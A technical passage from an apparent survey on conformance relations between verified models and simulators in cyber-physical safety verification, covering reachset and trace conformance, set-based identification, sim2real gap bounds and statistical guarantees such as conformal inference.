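A failure in M carries over to S only if S can reproduce the behaviour that causes it. In the example of the braking car with the obstacle at 10.5 m, S could not reproduce that behaviour.

If the verified model M contains the simulator S, every failure in S has a counterpart in M. Under reachset conformance, M can reach the same unsafe output at the same time, though possibly along a different trajectory. So if a valid proof shows that M is safe, but S is confirmed to violate the same requirement, the two models do not conform.

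A richer simulator usually shows behaviour that M's equations do not describe, so M can contain that behaviour only if its disturbance bound is large enough to cover the difference. None of these relations involves probabilities, so a ranking of failures by likelihood does not carry over from either model to the other.

### Conformance that feedback destroys

In many conformance tests, the engineer fixes the inputs in advance and compares the two models' outputs. In a closed loop, the controller chooses the inputs in response to the outputs, so models that conform for every fixed input may not conform in the loop.

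A made-up example with two outputs shows how. An unknown disturbance d is either 0 or 1. In both models the first output is y₁ = d. The controller then sends a command u, and the second output is

y₂ = u + d in M, and y₂ = u + 1 − d in S.

| | Outputs (y₁, y₂) if d = 0 | Outputs (y₁, y₂) if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M, fixed u | (0, u) | (1, u + 1) |
| S, fixed u | (0, u + 1) | (1, u) |
| M, feedback u = −y₁ | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
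| S, feedback u = −y₁ | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

For any fixed u, M and S both reach {0, 1} at the first step and {u, u + 1} at the second, so each is a reachset-conformant model of the other. But with the feedback u = −y₁, the second output y₂ is always 0 in M and either 1 or −1 in S. We can therefore prove that y₂ stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for M, but S violates this bound in every run.

The reachable sets don't show which second output follows which first output. In M, a high y₁ precedes a high y₂, while in S it precedes a low one. This difference doesn't appear in the reachable sets at any single step if u is chosen without using y₁, but the controller does use y₁ to choose u.

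Trace conformance fixes this problem. With u = 0, the traces of M are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and those of S are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing whole traces exposes the mismatch before anyone closes the loop. More generally, suppose that trace conformance holds for every input sequence and that S produces some trace under feedback. Replaying the controller's commands from that run to S, with the same disturbances, produces the same trace, so M can also produce it for those commands. The controller issues exactly those commands when it receives this trace, so M can produce the same run under feedback.

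The argument covers any controller whose commands depend only on the outputs so far, provided those outputs include everything the network reads. It fails, for example, if the network reads a camera image but the conformance test compared only positions. Simulation conformance is also sufficient under this condition, because it implies trace conformance. Lützow and colleagues point to feedback refinement relations, a variant of simulation relations, for designing controllers with guaranteed properties.

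The other remedy is to install the controller in both models and compare the closed loops. At the second step M reaches {0} and S reaches {−1, 1}, so a single run of S is enough to refute conformance. If the closed loop of S does conform, reachset conformance is enough for safety, without trace conformance. But the result holds only for this controller, so the engineer has to repeat the comparison after retraining the network.

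A crude verification tool that tracks u and d as separate intervals would have avoided the false proof by luck. With u between −1 and 0 and d between 0 and 1, it computes that y₂ lies between −1 and 1, which includes both outputs of S. Tools that carry relations between variables from step to step compute the exact value 0 for M, but they rely on a relation between y₁ and y₂ that does not hold in S.

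### Closeness in time and value

Containment makes sense only if M allows for uncertainty. A deterministic M has one trace for each initial state and input, and no richer model will reproduce it exactly. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) note that common industrial design tools, such as Simulink, mostly work with deterministic models, and therefore replace containment with a distance.

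Their measure has a tolerance τ in time and a tolerance ε in value. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if, for every sample y at time t in either trace, the other trace has a sample y′ at some time s with

|t − s| < τ and ‖y − y′‖ < ε.

If the systems switch between modes, such as gears, the two samples being compared must also come after the same number of switches. Two models are close if their traces stay close for the duration of the test whenever both models have the same start and input.

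Roehm and colleagues point out that approximate relations do not transfer a requirement unchanged. The definition of closeness determines how much to tighten it. To guarantee that S avoids the unsafe set U at time t, an engineer must prove that M keeps a distance of at least ε from U at all times between t − τ and t + τ. If S entered U at time t, M would have a sample in this interval within ε of the point S reached, which contradicts the proof.

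The car with the slow brake illustrates both tolerances. If the car in M brakes at exactly 5 m/s², it stops after 10 m, while the car in S, with its delay of 0.2 s, needs 12 m. With position as the output, ε must therefore exceed 2 m. With ε = 2.1 m and an obstacle at 11.5 m, the engineer must prove that the car in M stops within 9.4 m. The proof fails because that car needs 10 m, and the car in S hits the obstacle. With the obstacle at 12.5 m, the limit for the car in M is 10.4 m, so the proof succeeds, and the car in S stops in time. A tolerance in time cannot reduce ε here, because the two cars remain 2 m apart after they have stopped.

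If the output is the speed instead, S's speed is M's speed delayed by 0.2 s. A τ of 0.21 s and a tiny ε are then enough, and the tightening affects deadlines. Suppose the speed must be below 5 m/s from 1.1 s onwards. At 1.1 s, M meets this requirement at 4.5 m/s, but S is still moving at 5.5 m/s. The tightened requirement is that M be below 5 m/s from 0.89 s onwards, which M fails because its speed at 0.89 s is 5.55 m/s.

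Some requirements don't carry over at all. If M's output alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and S's alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, the traces are close for every ε once τ exceeds the time between consecutive samples, but a requirement that 0 come first holds in M and fails in S.

### Conformance testing as a search for counterexamples

An engineer who can run S could test the safety requirement on it directly, but Abbas and colleagues give several reasons for comparing the models anyway. A purchased component may not allow a formal proof, and nobody writes down every property that a complex machine should have. If S behaves much like a trusted M, some of that trust extends to behaviour that no requirement covers.

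Abbas and colleagues compare the two models by falsification, searching for a run that violates a closeness requirement. Their tool, S-TaLiRo, runs both models from the same initial state with the same input and treats the pair as one system. The requirement is written in metric temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with time limits. For each run, the tool computes a robustness value, which is positive if the requirement holds with a margin and negative if the run violates it. An optimiser then varies the inputs to push this value below zero. Abbas and colleagues use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

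Two traces that are close for some ε are also close for any larger ε, so a binary search can approximate the smallest ε for a given τ, with a new falsification run at each step. One experiment compared M, a simple automatic-transmission model of 69 blocks, with a richer commercial engine model that had 56 states and many black-box components. Over 104 s of arbitrary throttle movements, with τ set to 0.0005, the search gave an ε of about 4.883. The outputs were engine speed in revolutions per minute and vehicle speed in miles per hour. A difference of 4.9 is trivial for engine speed but considerable for vehicle speed, so a single ε for both is hard to interpret without first rescaling the outputs.

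The number also depends on the quality of the search, since it is roughly the smallest ε for which the optimiser found no violation, and another input might drive the models further apart. In a second experiment, Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions of a navigation model with 16 modes and tested whether each version, after entering a different mode from the original, would always rejoin it within 0.5 s. They ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests per version and found violations in 12 versions. For one of these, 13 searches found a violation and 7 missed it. No search found a violation in the remaining three versions, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that the alterations cannot affect this kind of conformance. Ten thousand tests per version make that plausible but don't prove it.

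### What measurements can and cannot establish

Data from a real machine can also refute conformance but not prove it, because conformance must hold for all starts, inputs, disturbances and times. A single measurement outside M's reachable set refutes it, but however many measurements fall inside, the next run may combine a gust and a command that nobody has recorded together. A proof is possible only if S is itself a model whose reachable sets a tool can compute. The engineer then has to show that an outer bound on the reachable set of S fits inside an inner bound on that of M, at every step and for every input.

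Even a refutation takes care, because sensors have errors. Suppose M's speeds after one second range from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s, the tool computes a range of 4.4 to 5.6 m/s, and the speedometer is accurate to 0.1 m/s.

| Measured speed | Possible true speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m/s | 4.9 to 5.1 m/s | certainly inside M's reachable set |
| 5.55 m/s | 5.45 to 5.65 m/s | undecided |
| 5.65 m/s | 5.55 to 5.75 m/s | outside M's reachable set, but the tool cannot tell |
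| 5.8 m/s | 5.7 to 5.9 m/s | refutes conformance |

Althoff therefore counts a measurement as a refutation only if its whole error range lies outside the over-approximation. He confirms that a measurement lies inside M's reachable set only if the error range fits within an under-approximation, a computed set certain to lie within that reachable set.

Trace conformance is harder to establish, because infinitely many true traces could have produced the same noisy recording. In 2023 Althoff wrote that no method could ensure trace conformance from uncertain measurements. Lützow and colleagues have since established it for recorded traces by including measurement noise among M's uncertainties. M then has to reproduce the measured values, and the guarantees apply to those values instead of the true ones. Lützow and colleagues also bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model.

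## How can a simple model be widened to cover a richer one?

If the simulator S produces outputs that the verified model M cannot reach, an engineer can either correct M's equations or enlarge its uncertainty sets. Enlarging the sets is often easier, because it requires only recorded runs of S and no explanation of what M leaves out. But it also adds behaviour to M that a safety proof must then cover, so the engineer wants the smallest sets that cover the recorded runs. Lützow and Althoff call the search for such sets reachset-conformant identification.

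### Solving for the smallest sets

The procedure has five steps.

1. Record runs of the target, which can be S or a real machine. For each run, keep the planned start, the planned inputs and the measured outputs.
2. Choose the equations of M and decide where uncertainty enters, for example in the start, the commands, the motion or the sensor readings.
3. Choose the directions in which each uncertainty set can extend. In the simplest case, each variable has its own direction and the set is a box.
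4. Compute how far each set must extend in each direction so that M can reach every recorded output.
5. Check the result on runs that played no part in step 4.

Step 4 is an optimisation problem. If yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the output measured at step k of run m, and Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(M) is M's reachable set for the same planned start and inputs, the problem is to

minimise Σₘ Σₖ size(Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(M)) subject to yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ ∈ Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(M) for all m and k.

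The decision variables are scaling factors, one per direction, and for linear models also a shift of each set's centre. The size of a reachable set is the sum of the half-widths of the smallest box around it. The objective function depends on the reachable sets rather than the uncertainty sets because the safety proof will use the reachable sets. Both the objective function and the constraints are linear in the decision variables, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem exactly.

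A made-up example shows how this works. M has one state, which starts at 0, and one noisy output:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9·xₜ + wₜ, yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The disturbance w lies between −a and a, and the sensor noise v between −b and b. M can reach outputs up to a + b after one step and up to 1.9a + b after two. For two-step runs, the program minimises the sum of these half-widths, 2.9a + 2b, while keeping each at least as large as the largest output recorded at that step.

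| Largest output at step 1 | Largest output at step 2 | Disturbance bound a | Noise bound b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The explanation that needs the smallest bounds is an accumulating disturbance if the deviations grow from one step to the next, and sensor noise if they stay the same. That explanation may not be the true one, so the bounds don't show what is physically wrong with M.

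If the engineer doesn't know all the parameters of M, such as a car's wheelbase, the method can search for them too, but this outer search may not find the best values. The resulting model still covers all recorded runs, because the method solves the linear program once more with the final parameters. If the form of the equations is also unknown, Lützow and Althoff use genetic programming, which generates random formulas and repeatedly recombines the most successful ones.

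### Tests in simulation and on a car

Lützow and Althoff first tested the method on four simulated systems whose true uncertainties they knew: two versions of a pedestrian model, the chaotic Lorenz system, and a system that computed each output from earlier outputs and inputs. For each system they generated 100 data sets of 20 test cases, with ten runs per test case. Given the true equations and the right directions, the method produced reachable sets as small as those of the true uncertainties, in 0.09 s on average. A variant that allowed only additive measurement errors produced sets 1.88 times as large on average. With unknown parameters, the sets were 1.02 times as large, although the method failed on 4% of the data sets. With unknown equations, which they tried only on the two nonlinear systems, the sets were 6.5 times as large.

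They then used recordings from EDGAR, an automated research car. Their M has five state variables (two position coordinates, steering angle, speed and heading) and contains no masses or tyre forces. Applied to 84 runs of six time steps each, the method assigned most of the mismatch to the sensors. The noise bounds were 2.82 and 1.84 for the two position readings, presumably in metres, and 0.79 for speed. The disturbances in the motion were at most 0.06.

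On 304 further runs of ten steps each, 98.9% of the measurements fell inside the reachable sets. If each time step counts as one measurement, about 33 of 3,040 fell outside. Each of these could come from a different run, so M may cover as few as 89% of the runs from beginning to end. When the method also fitted the vehicle's parameters, only 93.6% of the measurements fell inside.

Multiplying all the uncertainty sets by 3 covered every measurement, but it also increased the allowance for the first position reading to about 8.5 m, more than the width of two lanes. Lützow and Althoff suspect outliers in the data and suggest removing them instead. This is reasonable if a sensor malfunctioned, but if the car really moved that way, removing the measurement discards evidence against M.

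### Nonlinear models and stricter relations

For nonlinear models, the linear program uses a linear approximation of M around each planned run, and this approximation can reach states that M cannot. For example, if a model's next state is sin(w), its linear approximation is w, so the program allows w up to 0.5 to cover a measured value of 0.5. The actual model then reaches only sin(0.5) ≈ 0.479, short of the measurement. This is one reason why Lützow and Althoff tie the proof to the algorithm used in identification.

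ConfID, the more recent method of Lützow and colleagues, removes this restriction. It adds an error term to M large enough to cancel the error of the approximation. In the example, a term of up to 0.021 is enough, because 0.479 + 0.021 = 0.5. Lützow and colleagues prove that M can then reach everything that its linear approximation can reach, including all recorded outputs. The added term makes M slightly wider.

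ConfID can establish any of the three conformance relations from the previous section by changing only the constraints of the linear program. Reachset conformance allows each output to be explained by a different history of disturbances, while trace conformance requires a single history to explain the whole run. Simulation conformance requires each step to be explained separately, starting from the recorded state. In the paper's pendulum example, with two uncertainties in the start and three in each step, a ten-step run requires 185 auxiliary unknowns for reachset conformance but only 32 for trace conformance. Trace conformance therefore gives a smaller program, although it is the stricter relation and yields sets that are at least as large.

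The proof assumes that the engineer supplies M's equations and the directions of the sets, and that the equations have continuous second derivatives, which rules out models with abrupt gear changes. The uncertainties must also be able to move the outputs in every direction, since otherwise there may be no scaling large enough to cover the data. Lützow and colleagues prove only bounds on the probability that M covers runs outside the data. They tested ConfID on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot. Its models covered new behaviour more reliably than those from the simpler methods they compared it with, one of which draws a box around the residuals, and its sets were similar in size or smaller.

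### Building a conformant model from parts

A car maker may have data on the brakes and the steering long before a complete car exists. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Each part's model must conform for every starting state and input that can occur, and the description of each connection must include all its possible errors. In a feedback loop, an output may influence the input only from the next time step onwards.

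The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, even though feedback destroyed reachset conformance in that case. The second output there was always 0 in M but −1 or 1 in S. The theorem's proof describes the signal between the parts only by its set of possible values at each time step, and allows every combination of these values. It therefore treats M's command and disturbance as independent, as the crude tool in that example does, so M's range covers both outputs of S.

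The theorem doesn't cover a proof made with a more precise tool that tracks how the command depends on the disturbance. An engineer who relies on the theorem must therefore either combine the parts as loosely as the theorem's own proof does or establish trace conformance for them.

The experiments used a test bench with a car's brake. A hydraulic unit turns a requested pressure into an actual one, and the actual pressure and the friction at the disk determine the braking torque. In each of eight tests, the brake slowed the bench from the equivalent of 100 km/h at a requested pressure of 54 bar. The tests differed in temperature, moisture and corrosion. Lützow and colleagues first fitted one model to six of the tests, and its reachable sets also enclosed the other two.

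This evidence is encouraging but limited. Both held-out tests were dry, and all eight tests used the same requested pressure, so the results show little about other braking commands. With six scaling factors fitted to six tests, the probability bound in the same paper guarantees an average coverage of only one seventh. Lützow and colleagues write that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests.

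They then built a second model from two parts. For the hydraulic unit, they trained a small neural network on pressure data and added uncertainties to it. For the friction, they used a simple formula with its own uncertainties. The combined model covered the measured torques without further fitting, but its reachable sets were wider than those of the single model. Both parts had been fitted to all eight tests, so no unseen test remained to check the combined model. The problem with sharper tools doesn't arise here, because the torque at each step depends only on the pressure at that step.

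The reachable sets can grow quickly. After the team doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the old sets no longer covered the brake's response between 0.2 and 0.4 s. An update based on one new test raised the bound on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73.

### The cost of one more run

A made-up example shows what such an update can do to a proof. M is again

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9·xₜ + wₜ, with x₀ = 0,

and the residuals in all runs so far lie between −0.02 and 0.05. If w stays at 0.05, x rises towards 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. If w stays at −0.02, x falls towards −0.2. The long-run range is therefore −0.2 to 0.5, and a proof that x stays below 0.6 succeeds.

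Another run then contains a single residual of 0.08. To cover it, the engineer raises the upper bound on w to 0.08. This raises the upper end of the long-run range to 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, and the proof no longer holds.

| Residuals that M allows | Long-run range of x | Proof that x stays below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.05 | −0.2 to 0.5 | succeeds |
| −0.02 to 0.08 | −0.2 to 0.8 | fails |

The target may still be safe. Even if x is close to 0.5, it takes four residuals of 0.08 in a row to push it past 0.6. The data contain only one such residual, but M allows one at every step. As long as the target doesn't change, more data can only increase the total size of the smallest reachable sets, since they must still cover the old runs. More data therefore makes it more plausible that M covers S, but also makes M harder to prove safe.

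The engineer can sometimes recover the proof by recording where the large residual occurred. Suppose it occurred at x = −0.1, and no recorded residual above x = 0.3 exceeds 0.05. The engineer can then set the residual bound in M to 0.08 below x = 0.3 and 0.05 above it. From below 0.3, x can rise to at most 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35 in one step, and from there it again approaches at most 0.5. The proof succeeds, provided that residuals larger than 0.05 don't occur above x = 0.3. Each bound now rests on fewer recorded steps, so this assumption needs more data than a single bound for all states.

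### An error bound that varies with state and input

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, develop this idea into what they call a simulation gap function. Let f(x, u) be the next state that M predicts for the state x and the command u. The gap function γ(x, u) is a bound on how far the simulator's next state can be from f(x, u). The widened model is then

xₜ₊₁ ∈ f(xₜ, uₜ) + [−γ(xₜ, uₜ), γ(xₜ, uₜ)],

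with a separate bound for each state variable.

To find γ, Sangeerth and colleagues sample states densely enough that every possible state lies within ε of a sample. They start both models from each sample, apply each of a finite set of commands for one step, and record the difference. They then fit a formula, such as a weighted sum of x₁², x₁·x₂ and u, that is at least as large as every recorded difference and whose largest value is as small as possible.

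So far, the formula bounds the difference between the models only at the samples. The bound can be extended to other states by assuming that this difference is Lipschitz continuous in the state, which means that it changes by at most a constant L₁ times the distance between two states. The fitted formula has a similar constant, L₂. Between a sample and a state at most ε away, the difference can grow by at most L₁·ε and the formula can fall by at most L₂·ε. If every state is within ε of a sample, adding (L₁ + L₂)·ε to the formula therefore gives a bound for every state.

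The first case study is a pendulum in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with steps of 0.005 s. Denser sampling tightened the bounds:

| ε | Largest bound on the angle error per step | Largest bound on the angular velocity error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0110 | 0.0172 | 0.2028 |
| 0.0056 | 0.0076 | 0.0659 |
| 0.0022 | 0.0048 | 0.0555 |

In the middle row, the margin for states between the samples accounts for about 0.041 of the 0.066 in the last column. The finest sampling took about 1.9 hours, including the fitting. Halving ε requires about four times as many samples with two state variables, and would require 64 times as many with six.

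The controller had to keep the angle between 0 and 0.2 rad and the angular velocity between −0.5 and 0.5 rad/s. A controller designed for the original M let the simulated pendulum leave this range. One designed for the widened M kept it inside, but only for a smaller set of starting states. The two plotted runs begin in different states, and Sangeerth and colleagues note that both controllers would have succeeded from a starting state common to both sets. Widening M therefore helped by excluding starting states from which the controller could fail in the simulator.

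The second case study uses a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, simulated in Gazebo. The robot has to reach a target without touching any obstacle. Collecting the data and fitting the bounds took 7.3 hours. Again, the controller designed for the original M failed, this time by hitting an obstacle, and the one designed for the widened M succeeded.

The published bounds are too large to explain these successes. Even with the finest sampling, the margin for unsampled states allows an angle error of about 0.0027 rad per step, while a pendulum moving at 0.5 rad/s turns only 0.0025 rad in a step. An error in the same direction at every step would push the pendulum out of its range whatever the controller did. The Turtlebot moves at most 0.01 m per step, but the bound on each position coordinate is at least 0.056 m. No controller can be proved safe against all errors of this size, so the redesigned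 controllers were presumably built using smaller bounds or a different time step. The simulated runs still show that these controllers can work.

The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constants, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from a finite number of samples. If a true constant is larger than its estimate, the bound may fail between samples. A simulator in which a wheel suddenly loses grip may have no Lipschitz constant. The method also assumes that the next state in S depends only on the variables in M and the current command. The car with the delayed brake violates this assumption because its deceleration also depends on when the braking command began.

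### Error bounds from two known sets of equations

If the engineer knows the equations of both models, no samples are necessary. Suppose S calculates the pull of gravity on a pendulum with sin x, and M replaces sin x with x, a common simplification for small angles. By a standard result of calculus, the two differ by at most |x|³/6, which is 0.0013 for angles up to 0.2 rad. With the dimensions and time step of the pendulum above, gravity changes the angular velocity by about 0.074·sin x per step, so the error in the angular velocity is at most 0.0001 rad/s per step. This bound holds for every state in the range and involves no estimated constant. ConfID uses bounds of the same kind to compensate for its linear approximations.

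A bound for one step doesn't limit the error to the same size over a whole run. If each step can multiply an existing difference between the models by K and add a new error of up to δ, the difference after T steps is at most

δ·(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵀ⁻¹).

The total error never exceeds 10δ with K = 0.9, but it can reach 1,164δ after 50 steps with K = 1.1. Including the one-step error in M's disturbance bound is often less conservative than adding this total to the final result, because a reachability tool can then account for the controller correcting some of the errors along the way.

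The main limitation is that most test simulators cannot be fully analysed in this way, because they contain contact calculations, perception software and purchased components. An engineer can still derive bounds for the parts with known equations and use recorded data for the rest.

### Mismatch as a player in a game

In a safety proof, the mismatch and the disturbances both act against the controller, because it must withstand their worst combination. In Yang and Ozay's search for failures, the mismatch is instead a separate player that opposes the adversary.

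In the made-up example, suppose an adversary can add between −0.1 and 0.1 to x at each step and tries to push x above some limit, while the mismatch adds between −0.02 and 0.05. If the mismatch helps the adversary, x approaches at most (0.1 + 0.05)/0.1 = 1.5. If it opposes the adversary, x still approaches (0.1 − 0.02)/0.1 = 0.8.

| Mismatch per step | Limits that x provably never exceeds | Limits that the adversary can always break |
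|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.05 | 1.5 and above | below 0.8 |
| −0.06 to 0.08 | 1.8 and above | below 0.4 |

For a limit between 0.8 and 1.5, M cannot be used to prove safety or to predict a failure that is certain to occur in S. With the larger mismatch in the second row, this undecided range grows to 0.4–1.8. An engineer who widens M generously as a precaution therefore also loses the ability to predict some failures with certainty.

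## What is a proof worth when the error bound holds only with some probability?

When an engineer sets the disturbance bound W from recorded data, the disturbance in a later run may still fall outside W, but statistical methods can give an upper limit on how often this happens. A safety proof that uses W then shows that at most a small share of runs is unsafe, rather than that no run is.

### The largest of N samples

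Suppose an engineer measures the residual in N samples, drawn independently from one distribution, and takes the largest as the limit. A new sample from the same distribution exceeds this limit with probability at most ε, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

A residual is extreme if it is among the largest fraction ε of residuals that the distribution produces. The limit is too low only if none of the N samples is extreme. Each sample has probability 1 − ε of not being extreme, so the probability that none of them is extreme is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.01 and N = 459, this is just under 1%, so 459 samples give 99% confidence.

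The probability ε caps how often new samples exceed the error bound, while the confidence describes how often the procedure, repeated with fresh data, would produce a bound that meets that cap.

| Share of new samples above the limit | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| at most 5% | 59 | 90 |
| at most 1% | 299 | 459 |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| at most 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

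The formula requires no knowledge of the distribution or the simulator's code, but it assumes that the engineer sets only one number. Fitting six scaling factors to the data, as in the set-based identification described earlier, raises the number of samples needed for the same guarantee from 459 to about 1,300.

### Steps and runs

If each sample is a single step, the 1% applies to steps. If exceedances are independent and occur in 1% of steps, all residuals in a 100-step run stay within the limit with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of runs contain at least one step that the proof doesn't cover. Exceedances may not be independent, since a wet patch of road can cause ten in a row. Without independence, the engineer can only bound the chance of at least one exceedance by adding up the 100 per-step probabilities, which gives 1 and therefore no guarantee.

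The engineer can remedy this by lowering the share per step to 0.01%, which takes 46,050 independent samples, or by treating each whole run as one sample. For the second option, the engineer records 459 runs under the controller, notes the largest residual in each, and lets W contain all disturbances up to the largest of these values. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of new runs then contain a residual outside W. If the proof succeeds for this W and every run starts in X₀, at most 1% of new runs are unsafe, with the same confidence, because M includes all the others.

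The 459 runs contain 45,900 steps, so the amount of data hardly changes. But the steps within a run may now depend on each other in any way, and they come from the states the controller actually visits. However, the result holds only for this controller and this distribution of starting states and disturbances.

### A measured gap on two robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, applied the sampling bound to single steps of two robots. One was a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. The other walked on four legs. M was the same for both, a "unicycle" with a position (x, y) and a heading θ:

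x⁺ = x + Δ·v·cos θ, y⁺ = y + Δ·v·sin θ, θ⁺ = θ + Δ·ω

The commands are the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. The time step Δ was 0.033 s for the wheeled robot and 0.1 s for the walking one. M does not model the walking robot's legs. On the real robot, a separate walking controller turned v and ω into leg movements 1,000 times per second, so one step of M corresponded to 100 updates of that controller.

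Akella and colleagues collected each sample as follows.

1. Choose a random position, drive the robot to within 0.1 m of it, and record the state.
2. Choose a random speed and turning rate, and send them to the robot.
3. After one step of M, record the size of the difference between the robot's actual state and M's prediction.
4. Keep the command running for another second or so, so that the next sample starts from an unrelated place.

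For the wheeled robot, the largest difference in 600 sampled steps was 0.198. The sampling bound then gives 95% confidence that the difference stays below 0.198 in at least 99.5% of such steps. A larger set of 2,400 samples, which included the first 600, was consistent with this. For the walking robot, 100 samples supported a lower share of steps, 97%.

They then widened M by adding a random disturbance to each step, drawn uniformly from all disturbances up to the measured size. To verify a controller, they simulated it in random obstacle courses of up to 200 steps. A collision scored −1, and any other run scored the distance it covered along the shortest route to a goal. The lowest score in the sample is used as the largest residual was before, as a bound that at most a share ε of new courses will fall below. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, 299 courses are enough. The paper gives the number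 used as 300 in one place and 500 in another.

Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers before settling on the final ones. This weakens the stated confidence, because a poor controller has several chances to pass by luck. However, they then ran the final controllers on 20,000 courses, and the results agreed with the bound.

| | Wheeled robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within the measured limit (95% confidence) | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
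| Obstacles in each course | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Successful runs on hardware | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Failure rate still compatible with these runs (95% confidence) | up to 7% | up to 26% |

Both robots succeeded in every run without further tuning, which is good evidence that the method produces usable controllers. But the last row of the table shows how little so few runs can establish, and no theorem in the paper makes up for the small number of runs. The measured limit covers one step from a random state. If steps were independent and 99.5% of them stayed within the limit, that would guarantee only that 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout. At 97% per step, the guaranteed share of runs would be only 0.2%.

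The simulated courses also draw a new disturbance at every step, while a real error may persist. A robot that drifts 1 cm to the left at every step is 1 m off course after 100 steps. If the drift instead varies at random at each step, between 1 cm left and 1 cm right, the robot is less than 12 cm off course after 100 steps in more than 95% of runs.

A worst-case proof was not possible with these numbers. The figure of 0.198 combines metres and radians, but M allows all of it to affect the position. The wheeled robot drives at most 0.0066 m per step, so a worst-case disturbance could push it 30 times as far as it can drive.

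In another paper, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, the same team (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compared whole runs. They give each run a score that is negative if the run violates its requirement. They then use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new test using a statistical model of earlier results, to find the test setting with the lowest expected score in the simulator. They use it again to find the setting in which the scores of simulator and robot differ most on average. If the lowest expected score in the simulator is 0.5 and the largest average difference is 0.2, the robot's expected score is at least 0.3 in every setting. This holds with a chosen probability, provided that the expected scores vary smoothly with the setting. A single run can still fail, because the bound applies only to the average score.

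### Conformal inference

Conformal inference is another way to derive a limit from recorded scores. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure. The engineer sorts K independent scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in place p as the limit, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

A new score from the same distribution then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, because it is equally likely to have any rank among all K + 1 scores. It is therefore one of the p smallest with probability at least p/(K + 1).

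With 99 scores and δ = 0.01, p is 99, so the limit is the largest score. Conformal inference therefore needs only 99 runs for a 99% guarantee, compared with 459 under the sampling bound. But that 99% is an average over all the data sets the engineer might have recorded. For the one recorded, the chance that more than 1% of new runs exceed the limit can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. This matters less with more data, since with 10,000 scores the true share typically differs from the intended one by at most about half a percentage point.

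*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) combines conformal inference with reachability analysis for a simulator whose equations are unknown or too complex to analyse.

1. Record runs of S, and train a neural network to predict a whole run from its starting state. This network, the surrogate, serves as M.
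2. Compute a set that contains all the surrogate's predictions for all starts in X₀.
3. Record fresh runs of S, and score each by its largest prediction error over all variables and steps. Scaling factors make errors in metres and radians comparable.
4. Compute the conformal limit from these scores, and enlarge the set from step 2 by the corresponding error in every variable at every step.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the enlarged set contains every state of a new run of S. If the enlarged set doesn't intersect the unsafe set, the run is safe with at least that probability.

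Using one score per run greatly reduces the number of calibration runs needed. In one experiment, a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables for 100 steps, so each run had 1,200 predicted numbers. An earlier method bounded each number separately and added up the failure probabilities. According to Hashemi and colleagues, that method would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs for a 99.99% guarantee, while theirs needs about 10,000.

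### When the deployed system follows another distribution

So far the guarantee applies only to S. To extend it to the deployed system, Hashemi and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the distributions of runs in S and in deployment is at most τ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. An event with probability 95% in S therefore has probability at least 95% − τ in deployment.

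To guarantee a failure probability of at most ε in deployment, the engineer computes the conformal limit in S for a smaller failure probability,

ε̄ = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ),

where m is the number of calibration runs. This adjustment is called robust conformal inference. With ε = 0.2, τ = 0.15 and m = 10,000, ε̄ is about 0.05, so a 95% limit in S gives an 80% guarantee in deployment. No guarantee is possible if ε is not larger than τ. With a shift of 0.15, for example, the method can never guarantee 85% or more, however many runs of S the engineer records.

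Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems, and obtained the "deployed" versions by increasing the noise.

| System and change in noise variance | Assumed τ | Guarantee | Runs within the adjusted limit | Runs within the limit without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 1.8 times | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, 2.2 times | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator, 1.9 times | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

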